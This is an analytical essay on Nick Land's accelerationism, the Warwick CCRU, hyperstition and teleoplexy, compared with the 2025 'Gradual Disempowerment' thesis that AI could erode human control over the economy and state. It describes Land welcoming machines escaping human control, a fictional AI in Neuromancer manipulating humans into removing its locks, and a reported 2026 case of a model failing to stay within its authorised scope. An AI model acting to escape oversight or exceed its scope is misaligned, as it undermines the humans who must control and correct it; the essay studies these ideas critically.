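# Accelerationism and gradual disempowerment: two verdicts on capital escaping human control

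## Where the idea came from and what the main words mean

Accelerationism is the view that people should intensify the technological and economic process of capitalism and stop resisting it. The English philosopher Nick Land developed its most radical version in the 1990s, in which the process ends with machines that no longer need humans. Land welcomed this prospect. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. The researchers who introduced the term in 2025 want to prevent this loss.

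Land taught continental philosophy and borrowed from horror fiction, while the researchers of 2025 work on AI safety. Yet their accounts of how humans would lose control are similar. In both, firms and states compete, competition favours whatever gets results, and results depend less and less on people, so the outcome can arrive without anyone planning it. The question is whether they describe the same process and, if so, why Land hoped for it when the researchers fear it.

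The oldest texts come from the University of Warwick. Land and Sadie Plant, a theorist of technology and feminism, first presented their joint essay "Cyberpositive" at a 1992 symposium on drug culture, according to *Renegade Academia* (Reynolds, 2009), a feature that the music journalist Simon Reynolds wrote in 1999. Land's "Machinic Desire" followed in 1993. He read "Meltdown" at a Warwick conference in the spring of 1994, according to *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (Kritik Bakış, 2026), a reprint of a New Yorker article. These essays treat technology and capital as one self-expanding process, which Land named technocapital, and describe capitalism as an artificial intelligence that is assembling itself.

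A second group of texts dates from December 2017, when two science-fiction writers compared corporations to AI. In a talk entitled "Dude, You Broke the Future!", Charles Stross called corporations slow AIs, meaning artificial agents that pursue their own goals at the speed of human organisation. Ted Chiang argued in an essay for BuzzFeed News that the runaway machine Silicon Valley fears behaves much as companies already do. Both writers meant the comparison as a warning.

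The third is mainly one paper, "Gradual Disempowerment", published in January 2025 by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. They argued that economies and states serve people largely because they need human labour, and that AI could end that need. "Labour tether" is a short name for this dependence on human labour.

### Positive and negative feedback

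Land's account is based on the feedback loop, in which an effect acts back on its own cause. Feedback can be positive or negative, and these words describe the direction of the response, not whether it is good or bad.

Negative feedback corrects departures from a set point. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room cools to 18 and off when it warms past 20, which keeps the temperature near 20.

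A bank run is an example of the opposite, positive feedback, in which a change produces more change in the same direction. A bank keeps only a small part of its deposits in cash. Suppose a rumour sends ten depositors to withdraw their money, and the queue frightens twenty more into joining it, who then frighten forty. The bank soon runs out of cash, even if its loans were sound.

The strength of the response matters too. If ten frightened depositors frighten only five others, and those five frighten two or three, each group is smaller than the last and the total never passes twenty. The loop is still positive, but it dies out. A process runs away only when each round is larger than the one before. Even then, it stops when something runs out, in this case the cash, or when someone outside intervenes, as a central bank does when it lends to the bank and the queue disperses.

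Land also uses the thermostat as an example. *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) groups it with the governor of a steam engine as a device that holds a system in place. It describes modern capitalism as the opposite, a circuit in which commerce and industry "mutually excite each other in a runaway process". Wider markets make it profitable to build more machinery, machinery makes goods cheaper, and cheaper goods widen the market again. The institutions, habits and ideas that keep this circuit within human bounds act as its thermostat, and Land calls them the human security system.

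Land concluded from this circuit that the process has no purpose beyond its own growth and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". The shape of the loop alone does not establish that. A bank run also feeds on itself, yet every step depends on a depositor deciding to withdraw. Commerce and industry can likewise amplify each other while still needing human workers and buyers at every turn, and as long as the circuit needs people, they have some control over it. The 2025 paper takes up the question of how long the circuit will need them.

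### What Land and Plant read

The vocabulary of feedback came from Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics in the 1940s as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener valued negative feedback, the kind that keeps an organism alive and a society in order. Plant and Land accepted his description of feedback but preferred the positive kind. Reynolds explains that the title "Cyberpositive" refers to this reversal, and that they especially valued the tendency of markets to create disorder and weaken structures of control. They and Wiener had therefore reached opposite verdicts on the same mechanism by 1992, well before anyone wrote about gradual disempowerment.

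They took from Karl Marx the image of machinery that needs no outside mover. In notebooks of 1857–58, now called the *Grundrisse*, Marx described the automatic factory as "a moving power that moves itself", with the workers reduced to conscious links between its parts. Fillip's *Decapitalism, Left Scarcity, and the State* partly blames this phrase for a habit of treating technology as autonomous and forgetting that machines consume energy, usually from finite resources. Land quotes a different text, Marx's 1848 speech on free trade. Marx voted for free trade because it "hastens the social revolution". He expected it to drive the conflict between workers and owners to its extreme, after which the workers would end capitalism. Land also wants to hasten the process, but he doesn't expect a workers' revolution to end it, because he thinks capital already overturns itself more thoroughly than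 any revolutionaries could.

The most direct source is *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. Their word "deterritorialization" means the loosening of people, goods and habits from the arrangements that held them in place. When a labourer who owed work to one lord in one village starts selling his hours to any employer who pays, capitalism has deterritorialized his labour. They argue that capitalism keeps meeting and dissolving limits of this kind. In a passage that later accelerationists often quote, they ask whether the revolutionary path is to withdraw from the world market or to go further into it. They lean towards going further, and borrow Nietzsche's advice to "accelerate the process".

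Deleuze and Guattari also held that capitalism creates new limits as it removes old ones. Land blamed the new limits on politics rather than capital, as Lyddon points out in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*. This let Land imagine capital removing limits without creating new ones if politics got out of its way. Mark Fisher, who had been one of the Warwick group, later wrote in *Nihilism without negativity* (2008), a post on his blog k-punk, that capital consists of the tension between removing limits and imposing them, and that pure capital of the kind Land imagined may be no more than a fantasy. Fisher's reading is closer to the book. But he also suggested, less comfortably for Land's critics, that the limits may be what keeps capitalism from turning into "something new and inhuman".

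Cyberpunk, science fiction about computer networks and giant companies, supplied the plot. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), an artificial intelligence manipulates a crew of humans into removing the locks that its owners and the law have put on it. Plant told Reynolds that she found such novelists "more reliable witnesses" than theorists because they had no agenda to promote. Gibson's novels are also full of what Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, calls "vast, possibly even intelligent, megacorporations", an image close to the slow AI.

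### The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit

Plant came to Warwick from Birmingham in 1995 as a research fellow, with the promise of her own research centre, and several of her postgraduates came with her. The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or CCRU, dates from that October. Land, a lecturer in the philosophy department and her closest ally there, joined, as did Fisher, Steve Goodman (who makes music as Kode9), Anna Greenspan and Suzanne Livingston. Membership was loose. Monoskop's *Cybernetic Culture Research Unit* counts the writers Kodwo Eshun and Matthew Fuller and the art collective Orphan Drift as members, while Reynolds treats Eshun as an associate and the others as allies. "Cyberpositive", "Machinic Desire" and "Meltdown" all predate the unit, so they express the views of Plant and Land, or of Land alone, and not those of the group.

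The unit spent its first year on reading groups, seminars and a conference, Virtual Futures 96, that mixed talks with DJ sets. Relations with the university then worsened. The philosophy department had expected internet studies, Reynolds reports, but got a mix of cybernetics, Deleuze and Guattari, chaos theory and science fiction. In March 1997 Plant resigned to write full time, before anyone had completed the paperwork to make the unit a recognised centre. Land took over as director for one last year.

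Accounts of how the centre ended differ. Members believed that they had embarrassed the department and that it had closed them down, and their later publisher, Urbanomic, repeats this in its note. Andrew Benjamin, the department's director of graduate studies, told Reynolds that there was no conspiracy. He said the founder had left too early and the committees had never approved the centre, so officially it had never existed, although an office down his corridor had its name on the door. The lack of approval explains much of the ending, but not all of it. When the department assessed its publications, it did not count the work of Land and his students as philosophy, and Land resigned over this. According to the New Yorker article, he lost his job, but Reynolds, who spoke to both sides at the time, reports that he resigned.

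The group continued to work from rooms above a Body Shop in nearby Leamington Spa and published its journal, *Abstract Culture*, from 1997 to 1999. Its interests moved towards number mysticism and the occult, which did not interest Plant. Land had a breakdown and withdrew from public view. The group never formally disbanded but faded away in the early 2000s, and Land later reappeared in Shanghai.

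### The word "accelerationism"

The word "accelerationism" comes from Benjamin Noys, a British cultural theorist and a critic of the idea. Land did not use the word in the 1990s. Sources disagree about the year Noys coined it. *A Marxist heresy?*, an article in the journal Radical Philosophy, gives 2010, the year of Noys's book *The Persistence of the Negative*, as does a case study from REF 2021, Britain's national assessment of university research. The New Yorker article gives 2008.

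The earlier date is right. On 20 October 2008 Noys published a blog post, Leniency's *Accelerationism* (2008), that begins by calling the word "a term I've coined", though he allowed that someone might have proposed it without his knowledge. Roger Zelazny's novel *Lord of Light* had already used the word in 1967. Fisher took it up on his own blog the day Noys posted. The post also explains the confusion over the date. In it Noys quotes his own words, "to radicalise capitalism itself: the worse the better", which appear again in the 2010 book, so he evidently had the passage in draft and tried the word out online first.

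The New Yorker article is wrong about what Noys coined the word to describe. It says Land's vision, but the post does not mention Land. The post describes a strategy of pushing capitalism until it breaks, and its examples include the playwright Bertolt Brecht and the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard. Fisher made the link to Land that same day. Noys did not make it in print until *Malign Velocities* (2014), according to *The no-human future* (2026), QOSHE's reprint of an essay by the philosopher Vincent Le.

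Noys's accelerationists want more capitalism as a way out of it, while Land wants more capitalism and expects nothing to come after it. This difference matters for the definition of accelerationism. Noys himself supported neither position, and in the Leniency post he preferred Walter Benjamin's image of revolution as the human race reaching for the emergency brake.

The word has since spread to a left-wing current that wants to use capitalist technology for socialist ends, and to effective accelerationism, a movement in the technology industry that began in 2022. Far-right terrorists also use it for violence that they hope will start a race war and bring down the state, but that doctrine is separate from the theory discussed here. In the rest of this report, "accelerationism" without a qualifier means Land's version.

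### Argument mixed with fiction

The Warwick texts are hard to use as evidence of what anyone believed. Their writers called the genre theory-fiction and did not mark where the theory ended and the fiction began. Ccru's *Communique One* (1998), a message the unit sent to Reynolds, states that the group "retrochronically triggers itself from October 1995". The date is correct, but "retrochronically" means that the cause lies in the future. In Leamington the members credited several of their theories to a Professor Barker, and when Reynolds asked about him, Land said that they were now "a bit reluctant to say 'imaginary'".

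Restating each claim in ordinary language, and labelling it as a restatement, lets a reader judge whether it is true. Dismissing all this as a pose or accepting it uncritically loses the arguments. For example, "Meltdown" begins with "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity" and goes on to Renaissance rationality, ocean navigation and markets that "learn to manufacture intelligence". A rough restatement is that systematic calculation and long-distance trade have reinforced each other since the Renaissance until growth became self-sustaining, that markets now pay for machines that do intellectual work, and that governments notice late and try to regain control. Historians and economists can debate each of these claims.

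A plain restatement does lose something, and the unit's members would have objected to it. Judith Williamson, a cultural historian who debated them in public several times, complained to Reynolds that they applied ideas from the physics of complex systems to society as metaphors while denying that they were metaphors. Goodman answered that the parallels are real and that the same processes occur at every scale, from geology to culture. If he is right, "runaway circuit" is already a literal description of capital, and restating it plainly adds nothing. But if the phrase is a metaphor, as Williamson thought, a market's likeness to a feedback device proves nothing until someone names the parts of the loop and shows that each one drives the next. Her standard is the safer one, and it is just as fair to apply it to the slow-AI essays and the 2025 paper.

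## The claim that capitalism is an artificial intelligence

For more than thirty years, Land has defended the claim that the growth of capitalism and the growth of machine intelligence are the same process. He stated it most clearly in a short conference talk, *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence* (2014), where he said this identity was the only question that had guided him for twenty years. Tuomas's Lithuanian-language article on Land's philosophy, *Akseleracijos ekstazė* (2022), reports that he called capitalism and AI the same phenomenon in a 2017 interview.

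The talk relies on an argument that Land developed in the early 1990s, in prose that obscures most of its steps. The argument has four premises, each partly true. Land's preferred conclusion doesn't follow from them, but a weaker version does, and the AI boom of 2025 and 2026 has made that version much easier to believe.

### The essays of 1992 to 1994

The Warwick philosophy journal *Pli* published Land's "Circuitries" in 1992, and the essay is now in *Fanged Noumena*, a 2011 collection of his work. The essay begins from the idea that "technics is increasingly thinking about itself", where technics means technology as a whole. Land guessed that AI might overtake biological intelligence within a few decades. He compared human brains to medieval villages, where engineering began but could not get far. His point was that thinking happened to start in brains but is not tied to them, and the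 rest of his argument depends on this.

The essay then distinguishes two kinds of positive feedback. A short-range runaway circuit grows in a burst and collapses, as a bank run does. A long-range runaway circuit redesigns itself as it grows. Land takes his examples of this from Nietzsche, Freud and the chemist Ilya Prigogine, but a simpler one is a machine-tool maker that uses its lathes to build better lathes, so that its factory works differently as it gets larger. Land complains that Wiener's followers recognised only the bursts and therefore concluded that positive feedback always destroys the system it runs in. He thinks capitalism is a long-range circuit.

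"Machinic Desire", published in Textual Practice in 1993, applies the idea to markets. Land calls them the "immanent intelligence" of the economy, meaning that the thinking happens in the trading itself rather than in a planner's head. On this view, rescuing an economy from markets would be like curing a worker of false beliefs by removing the worker's cortex. Land also denies that greed explains why capital accumulates. He describes the rich investor who sets out to double ten billion dollars as a servo-mechanism, a device like power steering that responds to feedback and has no wishes of its own. He adds that automated finance is already replacing this investor. The essay also calls the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future", but its argument doesn't depend on this claim about time.

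*Cyberpositive* (Plant and Land, 1994) opens with troubles that filled the news at the time, among them AIDS, software viruses, failing economic management, waves of refugees and the decay of the nation state. Most observers saw a catastrophe, which Plant and Land define as the past coming apart. They propose the word "anastrophe" for the future coming together, and claim that "crisis is convergence misinterpreted by mankind". In terms of feedback, each trouble is a regulator failing. An observer who expects regulation sees only the failure, while Plant and Land see another order forming that doesn't need the regulator. The list is weak evidence for this, because it doesn't show on its own that the troubles reinforce one another. An epidemic and a software virus both spread by positive feedback, but either can die out on its own, as short-range circuits do.

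Land comes closest to naming a mechanism in *Meltdown*. Employers treat technology as a substitute for wage labor and buy a machine when it costs less than the worker. They also split work into ever smaller and simpler steps, which are easier to hand to machines. Owners gain from this only as long as they put profit first, so their personal tastes have little effect on where it leads.

In the essay, Land also predicted that AI would arrive through "connectionist" systems, networks that learn from examples and whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. He dismissed expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists, as caged. He was right, since today's leading systems are networks that learn from examples.

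### Four premises and a conclusion

None of these texts sets out its argument in order. A reconstruction, which is not Land's own wording, runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is problem-solving guided by feedback, whatever it runs on.
2. Markets solve problems in this way.
3. The profits from solving them buy better machinery for solving more.
4. This machinery takes over more and more of the problem-solving from people.
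5. So the growth of capital and the growth of machine intelligence are one process.

The conclusion could mean at least three things. Markets may resemble an AI, because both correct errors without a central planner. Markets may literally be an AI, in which case the London Stock Exchange was already part of a thinking machine in 1850. Or markets may be producing an AI, in that the pursuit of profit leads people to build thinking machines, even if no market is one today.

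Land's evidence in 2014 was mostly resemblance. He pointed out that defenders of free markets and researchers on intelligent machines use the same words, such as spontaneous order, self-organisation and emergence. He mentioned Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, work on complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, and robots that are built from simple parts and behave in ways nobody programmed. He also saw a parallel with politics in the researchers who had stopped building AI and started working on how to protect people from it. All this shows that two groups share a vocabulary, so Williamson's complaint about metaphors applies here too.

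Near the end of the talk, Land asked whether a "convergence" between capitalism and AI was becoming starker. Because things can converge only while they are still apart, this wording implies that the two are separate processes heading for the same destination. That is also the most natural meaning of "teleological identity", since teleology concerns the ends toward which things move.

thedangerousmaybe, in *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, a blog essay about what kind of statement the thesis is, also takes it to mean that capitalism is the process by which artificial superintelligence becomes real. But the essay goes on to treat the thesis as a strict identity, on a par with A = A. One reader replied that this goes too far. Some tendencies in capitalism push towards something like AI, the reader argued, and whatever emerges will change what capitalism is, so it cannot have been there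 all along.

The reader is right, I think most philosophers would agree, though not because an identity has to be true by definition.

If capitalism and AI were the same thing, as experiments showed water and H2O to be, whatever is true of one would be true of the other, and it isn't. Governments paid for much of the early research on AI, and in 1974 a program from the Soviet Union, which had abolished private ownership of industry, won the first world computer chess championship. Capital had already grown for centuries through ships, land and cotton. Nick Land could reply that states in military competition behave much like firms, but then the process he describes is competition, and capitalism is only one form of it.

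### Testing the premises

The premise about intelligence is so broad that a thermostat would count as slightly intelligent, because it solves a problem by feedback. In a 2013 article on Land in the journal e-flux, the political theorist Alex Williams relayed a related objection from the philosopher Ray Brassier. If thought is just one more difference among material things, then everything thinks a little, and nothing explains why one inference is valid and another is not. That is a serious problem for Land's philosophy as a whole. The argument about capital can still work if we treat intelligence as a matter of degree, measured by the range of problems a system can solve, but "markets are intelligent" then becomes a modest claim.

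Markets do solve problems in this modest sense. Suppose a frost kills coffee trees in Brazil. The price of coffee rises, drinkers in Oslo buy less, a roaster switches to cheaper beans, and a farmer in Vietnam plants more, though none of them needs to know about the frost. The Austrian school of economists described prices as carriers of information. *Norbert Weiner*, an essay on Land's sources from neonvagabond.xyz, argues that once capitalism looks like a circuit that processes information, applying cybernetics to it becomes almost necessary.

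But the coffee market works by negative feedback. Scarcity raises the price, and the higher price reduces the scarcity. The best evidence that markets are intelligent therefore comes from the kind of feedback that Land associates with the human security system. Land knew equilibrium economics and expected a theory of increasing returns and lock-in to absorb it. Returns can increase, for example, when a product becomes more useful as more people own it. Markets can have both kinds of feedback, just as an animal keeps its temperature steady while it grows. Land's division, which assigns runaway feedback to markets and stabilizing feedback to politics, is too simple.

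It is harder to say whether a price system has goals or only effects. Land uses the word "teleonomy", which Tyler, in *The Future Takes Care of Itself*, explains as goal-directed behaviour that needs no conscious intention. One test for it is to block the usual way a system reaches a result and see whether it reaches the same result another way. A thermostat passes because it runs the heating for longer when someone opens a window. The coffee market passes too, because when one crop is lost, other growers replace it.

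For capital as a whole, the result would have to be growth, and the evidence on that test is mixed. Fund managers who stop seeking profit lose their investors and others replace them, so profit-seeking continues even when the people change. But in the early 1930s American output fell by more than a quarter, and price changes did not quickly restore it. Land himself mentions a conflict inside the system. Every firm wants consumers to spend freely, but it also wants to hold down workers' pay, and the workers and consumers are the same people. A single agent that aimed at growth would have to resolve this conflict, whereas firms in a market economy act on both wishes.

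People and firms have goals, but the economy as a whole mostly has effects. Whether a single corporation counts as an agent is a separate question. Tyler similarly objects that Land treats a historical tendency as an agent, and that Land's vocabulary obscures labour, law and colonial violence. This objection defeats the claim that markets are an AI with its own aim, but it is much weaker against the claim that markets are building an AI. AI will get built if enough firms separately find it profitable, even if the economy as a whole has no such goal.

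The premise that profits buy better machinery is true on average, but not always. Some profits go to dividends or owners' houses instead, and a firm without competitors can keep running its old machines. The share of profit reinvested in machinery varies by industry and period.

The premise that machinery takes over from people is older than AI. Mackay and Avanessian, in *#ACCELERATE#*, trace it from Marx, who saw the knowledge in a machine as an alien power confronting the worker, to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, which raised the possibility that humans are only pollinators for machines. In the 1970s the French Marxist Jacques Camatte concluded that capital had already become independent of human will. This was premature, because capital still needed people as workers, managers and customers. Land avoids this mistake by saying that capital keeps its human features only as "a symptom of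 underdevelopment". That makes his premise hard to refute, because anyone still at work can be taken as a sign that the process is unfinished. Testing it would require a measure of how much problem-solving people have handed over.

### A model of the brake

A small calculation shows what the argument needs from politics. It is an illustration and not Land's. Capital starts at 100 and grows by 10% each round. In the same round a political brake, which stands for taxes, regulation and labour law, removes a fraction k of everything above 100. If x is the capital at the start of a round, the next round starts with

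x + 0.1x − k(x − 100).

With k = 0.3, capital goes from 100 to 110, then to 118, then to 124.4, and approaches 150. At 150 the growth is 15 and the brake removes 0.3 × 50, which is also 15. In general, capital settles at 100k/(k − 0.1) if k is larger than 0.1.

| Strength of the brake (k) | What happens to capital |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | settles at 150 |
| 0.2 | settles at 200 |
| 0.15 | settles at 300 |
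| 0.11 | settles at 1,100 |
| 0.1 | grows by 10 every round without limit |
| 0.05 | runs away, at a rate that falls towards 5% a round |

The loop between capital and machinery is the same in every row, and only the strength of the brake differs. Near the threshold, a slightly weaker brake lets capital settle at a much higher level. Reducing k from 0.15 to 0.11 nearly quadruples that level.

In these terms, Land claims that politics is k and that capital shrinks it. In "Meltdown", he argues that capital which can move anywhere on the planet takes away the advantages of rich countries, and that their welfare states then decay. He later added speed as a second reason, predicting that people would be too slow to deal with the process coherently. A parliament that needs five years to regulate a product that changes every year has a small k, however strict its law.

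A shrinking k does not guarantee a runaway. Suppose k halves whenever capital doubles. If k starts at 0.3, capital never settles, whereas a fixed k of 0.3 would hold it at 150. If k starts at 0.5, capital settles at about 138, but a boom that lifted it above about 362 would leave the brake too weak to bring it back. Land's argument requires the brake to weaken fast enough, or to start weak enough, and he gives no reason to think either is true.

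Land's own history also has k rising for a long time. He says commerce escaped its owners' control in the late nineteenth century. Fascist and social democratic governments then tightened their hold, and this order entered its crisis only in the 1980s. By that account, capital provoked a stronger brake for most of a century before weakening it.

The brake can also come from a company's managers rather than from politics. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it shelved a planned release after a model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Land's scheme does not allow for the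 managers of a company at the centre of the process slowing it down, as OpenAI's managers did in both cases.

### Growth and intelligence

Land would also reject the model because it treats runaway feedback as a number getting larger. In "Circuitries", he argues that the followers of Wiener trivialised positive feedback in this way. In his account, a long-range circuit also changes its own rules. The model's rules stay fixed, and its "capital" could be anything that compounds.

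He has a point, but it also counts against his thesis. If a country builds a second bakery next to every bakery it has, it doubles its capital in bakeries without improving its ability to solve new problems. Problem-solving ability can also grow while capital shrinks, as when a cheaper computer does more than the expensive one it replaces. Growth of capital is therefore not the same as growth of intelligence, or a reliable sign of it. The two rise together only where the money goes into better ways of solving problems.

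"Meltdown" forecasts an accelerating process, with thresholds in 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half the one before, so the series runs out in 2012, the year that the editors of *Fanged Noumena* also name. Growth at a steady 10% never reaches infinity. To reach it by a fixed date, the rate of growth must itself keep rising, which could happen if each generation of machines sped up the design of the next. Land may have meant the forecast half as a joke, but it is the only one in these essays precise enough to be proved wrong, and no such runaway growth had happened by 2012.

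Williams also reports an objection from the philosopher Reza Negarestani, who doubts that computation could ever drive such a process. Nature is continuous, but computers work in separate steps and round off their measurements. In a system like the weather, a tiny rounding error grows until the forecast is useless. This limits what a computer can predict, but people cannot predict the weather a month ahead either, and a machine can outperform them at many tasks without modelling nature exactly.

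### Williams's objection and the AI boom

Williams had a simpler objection of his own. Land had promised a succession of shocks from the future, but capitalism was delivering "marginally improved consumer gadgetry" amid political inertia. Williams argued in e-flux that the process Land relied on had stalled, and that capital alone would not produce anything radically new. He also accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration, because everything was moving fast within rules that never changed. This was a fair description of 2013, a year after Land's series ended, when the most celebrated new products were phones.

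It is no longer fair as a description of AI. METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task can be, in the working time of a skilled human, before a system fails at it half the time. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Three years later the figure for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, though METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that its tasks cannot measure reliably above that length. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score went from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026, according to QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

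Recent capital spending fits the pattern that Land's premises describe. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*). Much of that money pays for data centres. Profit-seeking firms are buying problem-solving machinery on a scale that few people expected in 2013.

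The figures that matter most for Land concern the loop in which machines help to design the next machines. Anthropic, which makes Claude, stated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic reported these numbers about itself and used its own models to make the second estimate, so they deserve some caution. Even if they are much too high, they are the kind of evidence that the premise about machines taking over lacked in the 1990s.

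Outside the laboratories, the evidence is closer to what Williams described. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit had stayed at 37%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reported research by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

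Williams was therefore wrong that capitalism had stopped innovating, though the effects of AI on most firms and customers are still modest. The AI boom supports the claim that markets are building an AI, but not the claim that they already are one, because the new systems run in particular data centres, and engineers design them, investors pay for them and managers can switch them off.

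## How the future was said to act on the present

Land described the building of AI as if its cause lay in the future, although engineers and investors build it for reasons they have now. In "Machinic Desire" he called capitalism's history "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself from the resources of its enemy, human society.

A few pages earlier, Land gives a biological comparison that makes this less strange. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had suggested that life began in clay, where crystals copied their own patterns and pieces of DNA formed on them, until eventually DNA could copy itself without the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought a similar change was now under way, with machines in the place of DNA and living things in the place of the clay. Someone who knew the outcome could say that DNA had used the clay to assemble itself, even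 though no DNA existed when the first crystals formed.

The sentence could mean several things. A later machine might literally cause earlier events. People who believe in such a machine might bring it about by acting on their belief, which the Warwick writers called hyperstition. Or a process that amplifies itself might come to look purposeful although nobody chose the purpose, for which Land later coined the word "teleoplexy". These claims need very different amounts of evidence, and Land moves between them without saying so.

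### Literal backward causation

Some of Land's sentences are hard to read any other way. In "Circuitries", he wrote, "We are programmed from where Cyberia has already happened". Cyberia is his name for a world of networked machines. *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, a journalist's profile in The New World, takes him almost at his word and describes AI as in effect communicating with its own future. It quotes his recent remark that our common culture has been edited by "intelligences that we are yet to fully encounter".

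Moioli gives a more careful account in *Pensare sull'orlo del collasso* (2020), an Italian study of Land's theory of time. He attributes to Land the claims that the future is as real as the past and that it interferes with the present, but points out that Land's *Templexity* (2014) repeatedly rejects naive time travel. He also thinks "backward causation" is the wrong name for Land's idea, because it still assumes that time is a straight line, only with its direction reversed. In his version, stories about the future work as attractors that draw present events towards what they describe.

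In physics, an attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble. Gravity and the slope of the bowl move the marble at every moment, without any influence from the future. Calling a future AI an attractor therefore doesn't require the future to act on the present.

Land also argues from physics. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder, and its total rises over time, which gives physicists a way to tell the past from the future. Living things, cities and market economies build order inside themselves and push disorder into their surroundings. Land suggests that if rising entropy marks the direction of time, time runs backwards wherever entropy falls.

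A local drop in entropy does not reverse time, because the direction of time depends on total entropy. A freezer lowers the entropy of the water it turns to ice but raises the entropy of the kitchen by more, and the ice never forms before someone fills the tray. Moioli also draws on the philosopher Huw Price, who argues that the difference between past and future comes from the human point of view and not from the basic laws of physics. Even if Price is right, his argument applies to a falling cup as much as to capitalism. It gives no reason to think that a future AI, in particular, is shaping the present, and nothing in the history of capitalism seems to need that explanation.

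### Hyperstition

The word "hyperstition" combines "hype" and "superstition". Avanessian and Hennig, in *Who's Afraid of (Left) Hyperstitions?*, define hyperstitions as fictions that bring about the conditions that make them real. O'Sullivan, in *Accelerationism, Hyperstition and Myth-Science*, credits Land with coining the term at the CCRU, though Martel, in a dissertation, thinks nobody can be sure where it came from. The CCRU defined a hyperstition as a piece of culture that makes itself real, a fiction that works as a time-travelling device, an intensifier of coincidences, and a call to the Old Ones, the ancient gods of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.

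Land was plainer in an interview, *Hyperstition* (Carstens and Land, 2009), which describes a hyperstition as "a positive feedback circuit including culture as a component". Unlike a superstition, which is merely a false belief, a hyperstition helps to cause what it describes. Land's main example is cyberspace, which he said began as an idea in fiction and helped to attract the investment that turned it into working technology. He also said that believers treated Jerusalem as a city with a special destiny, and put so much political effort into it that it acquired one. But in the same interview he called human minds incubators for intrusions into history, so the plain version doesn't cover everything he meant.

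Moioli doubts the cyberspace example. He finds no evidence that the internet's developers took ideas from Gibson's *Neuromancer*, and thinks the novel looks like an ancestor of the web only in hindsight. This doesn't quite answer Land, who was talking about investors' money, not engineers' designs, but Land offered no evidence about the investors either.

The larger gap is that Land didn't explain when hyperstition works. He said only that it needs "favorable" circumstances and that these required further investigation. Martel calls the theory underdeveloped, which seems fair on this point.

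Investors' expectations can decide whether a machine gets built only if the machine is possible and its funding is in doubt. Suppose a laboratory needs $60 billion to build a machine, and investors provide $100 billion multiplied by the probability they give to its success. If they think success is 70% likely, the laboratory gets $70 billion and builds the machine. If they think it is 50% likely, the laboratory gets $50 billion and fails. Either way, their expectations seem to have been sound. But if the machine would cost $120 billion, even complete confidence would raise too little money, and if it is a perpetual motion machine, no amount of money would be enough.

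In a bank run, depositors who expect the bank to run out of cash can make it happen just by withdrawing their money. Moioli's example of a cryptocurrency is similar, since its price rises when people who expect it to rise buy it. Powerful AI is different, because people who believe in it can pay for computers, but their belief can't make a program any more capable.

### The AI boom as an example

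OpenAI's expansion since 2025 shows how expectations about future AI can drive present investment. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the blog post "Reflections" that the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people can. Later that month OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. OpenAI's sales were a tiny fraction of that sum, so the plan made sense only to people who expected much more capable systems.

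The money bought computing power, and part of the first site, in Abilene, Texas, began operating that year. AI systems kept improving, and scores on the FrontierMath mathematics test rose steeply. Anyone who had believed the forecast could now point to results, and the largest technology companies raised their spending plans for 2026.

Altman's post didn't start this loop by itself. The partners must have been negotiating before he published it, and they had already seen ChatGPT attract a huge number of users. The scores are evidence of progress, so the forecast was at least partly right. But a high score on a mathematics test is not AGI, and the effects of AI on most firms were still modest.

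Some of the apparent confirmation is also circular. When companies buy chips because they expect powerful AI, chip makers' sales rise. An investor who treats those sales as independent evidence that powerful AI is coming counts the same expectation twice. Hyperstition is most useful for describing this part of the boom, because it draws attention to how much of the evidence the forecast itself produced.

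### Teleoplexy

Hyperstition needs a story and people who believe it, but Land's 2014 essay "Teleoplexy", in Mackay and Avanessian's collection, describes a process that can happen without either. He starts from an old complaint about modern life, that the means of production have become its ends. Suppose a port buys a crane to unload ships faster. Paying for the crane then becomes a reason to attract more ships, and when the ships start queuing, the port buys a second crane.

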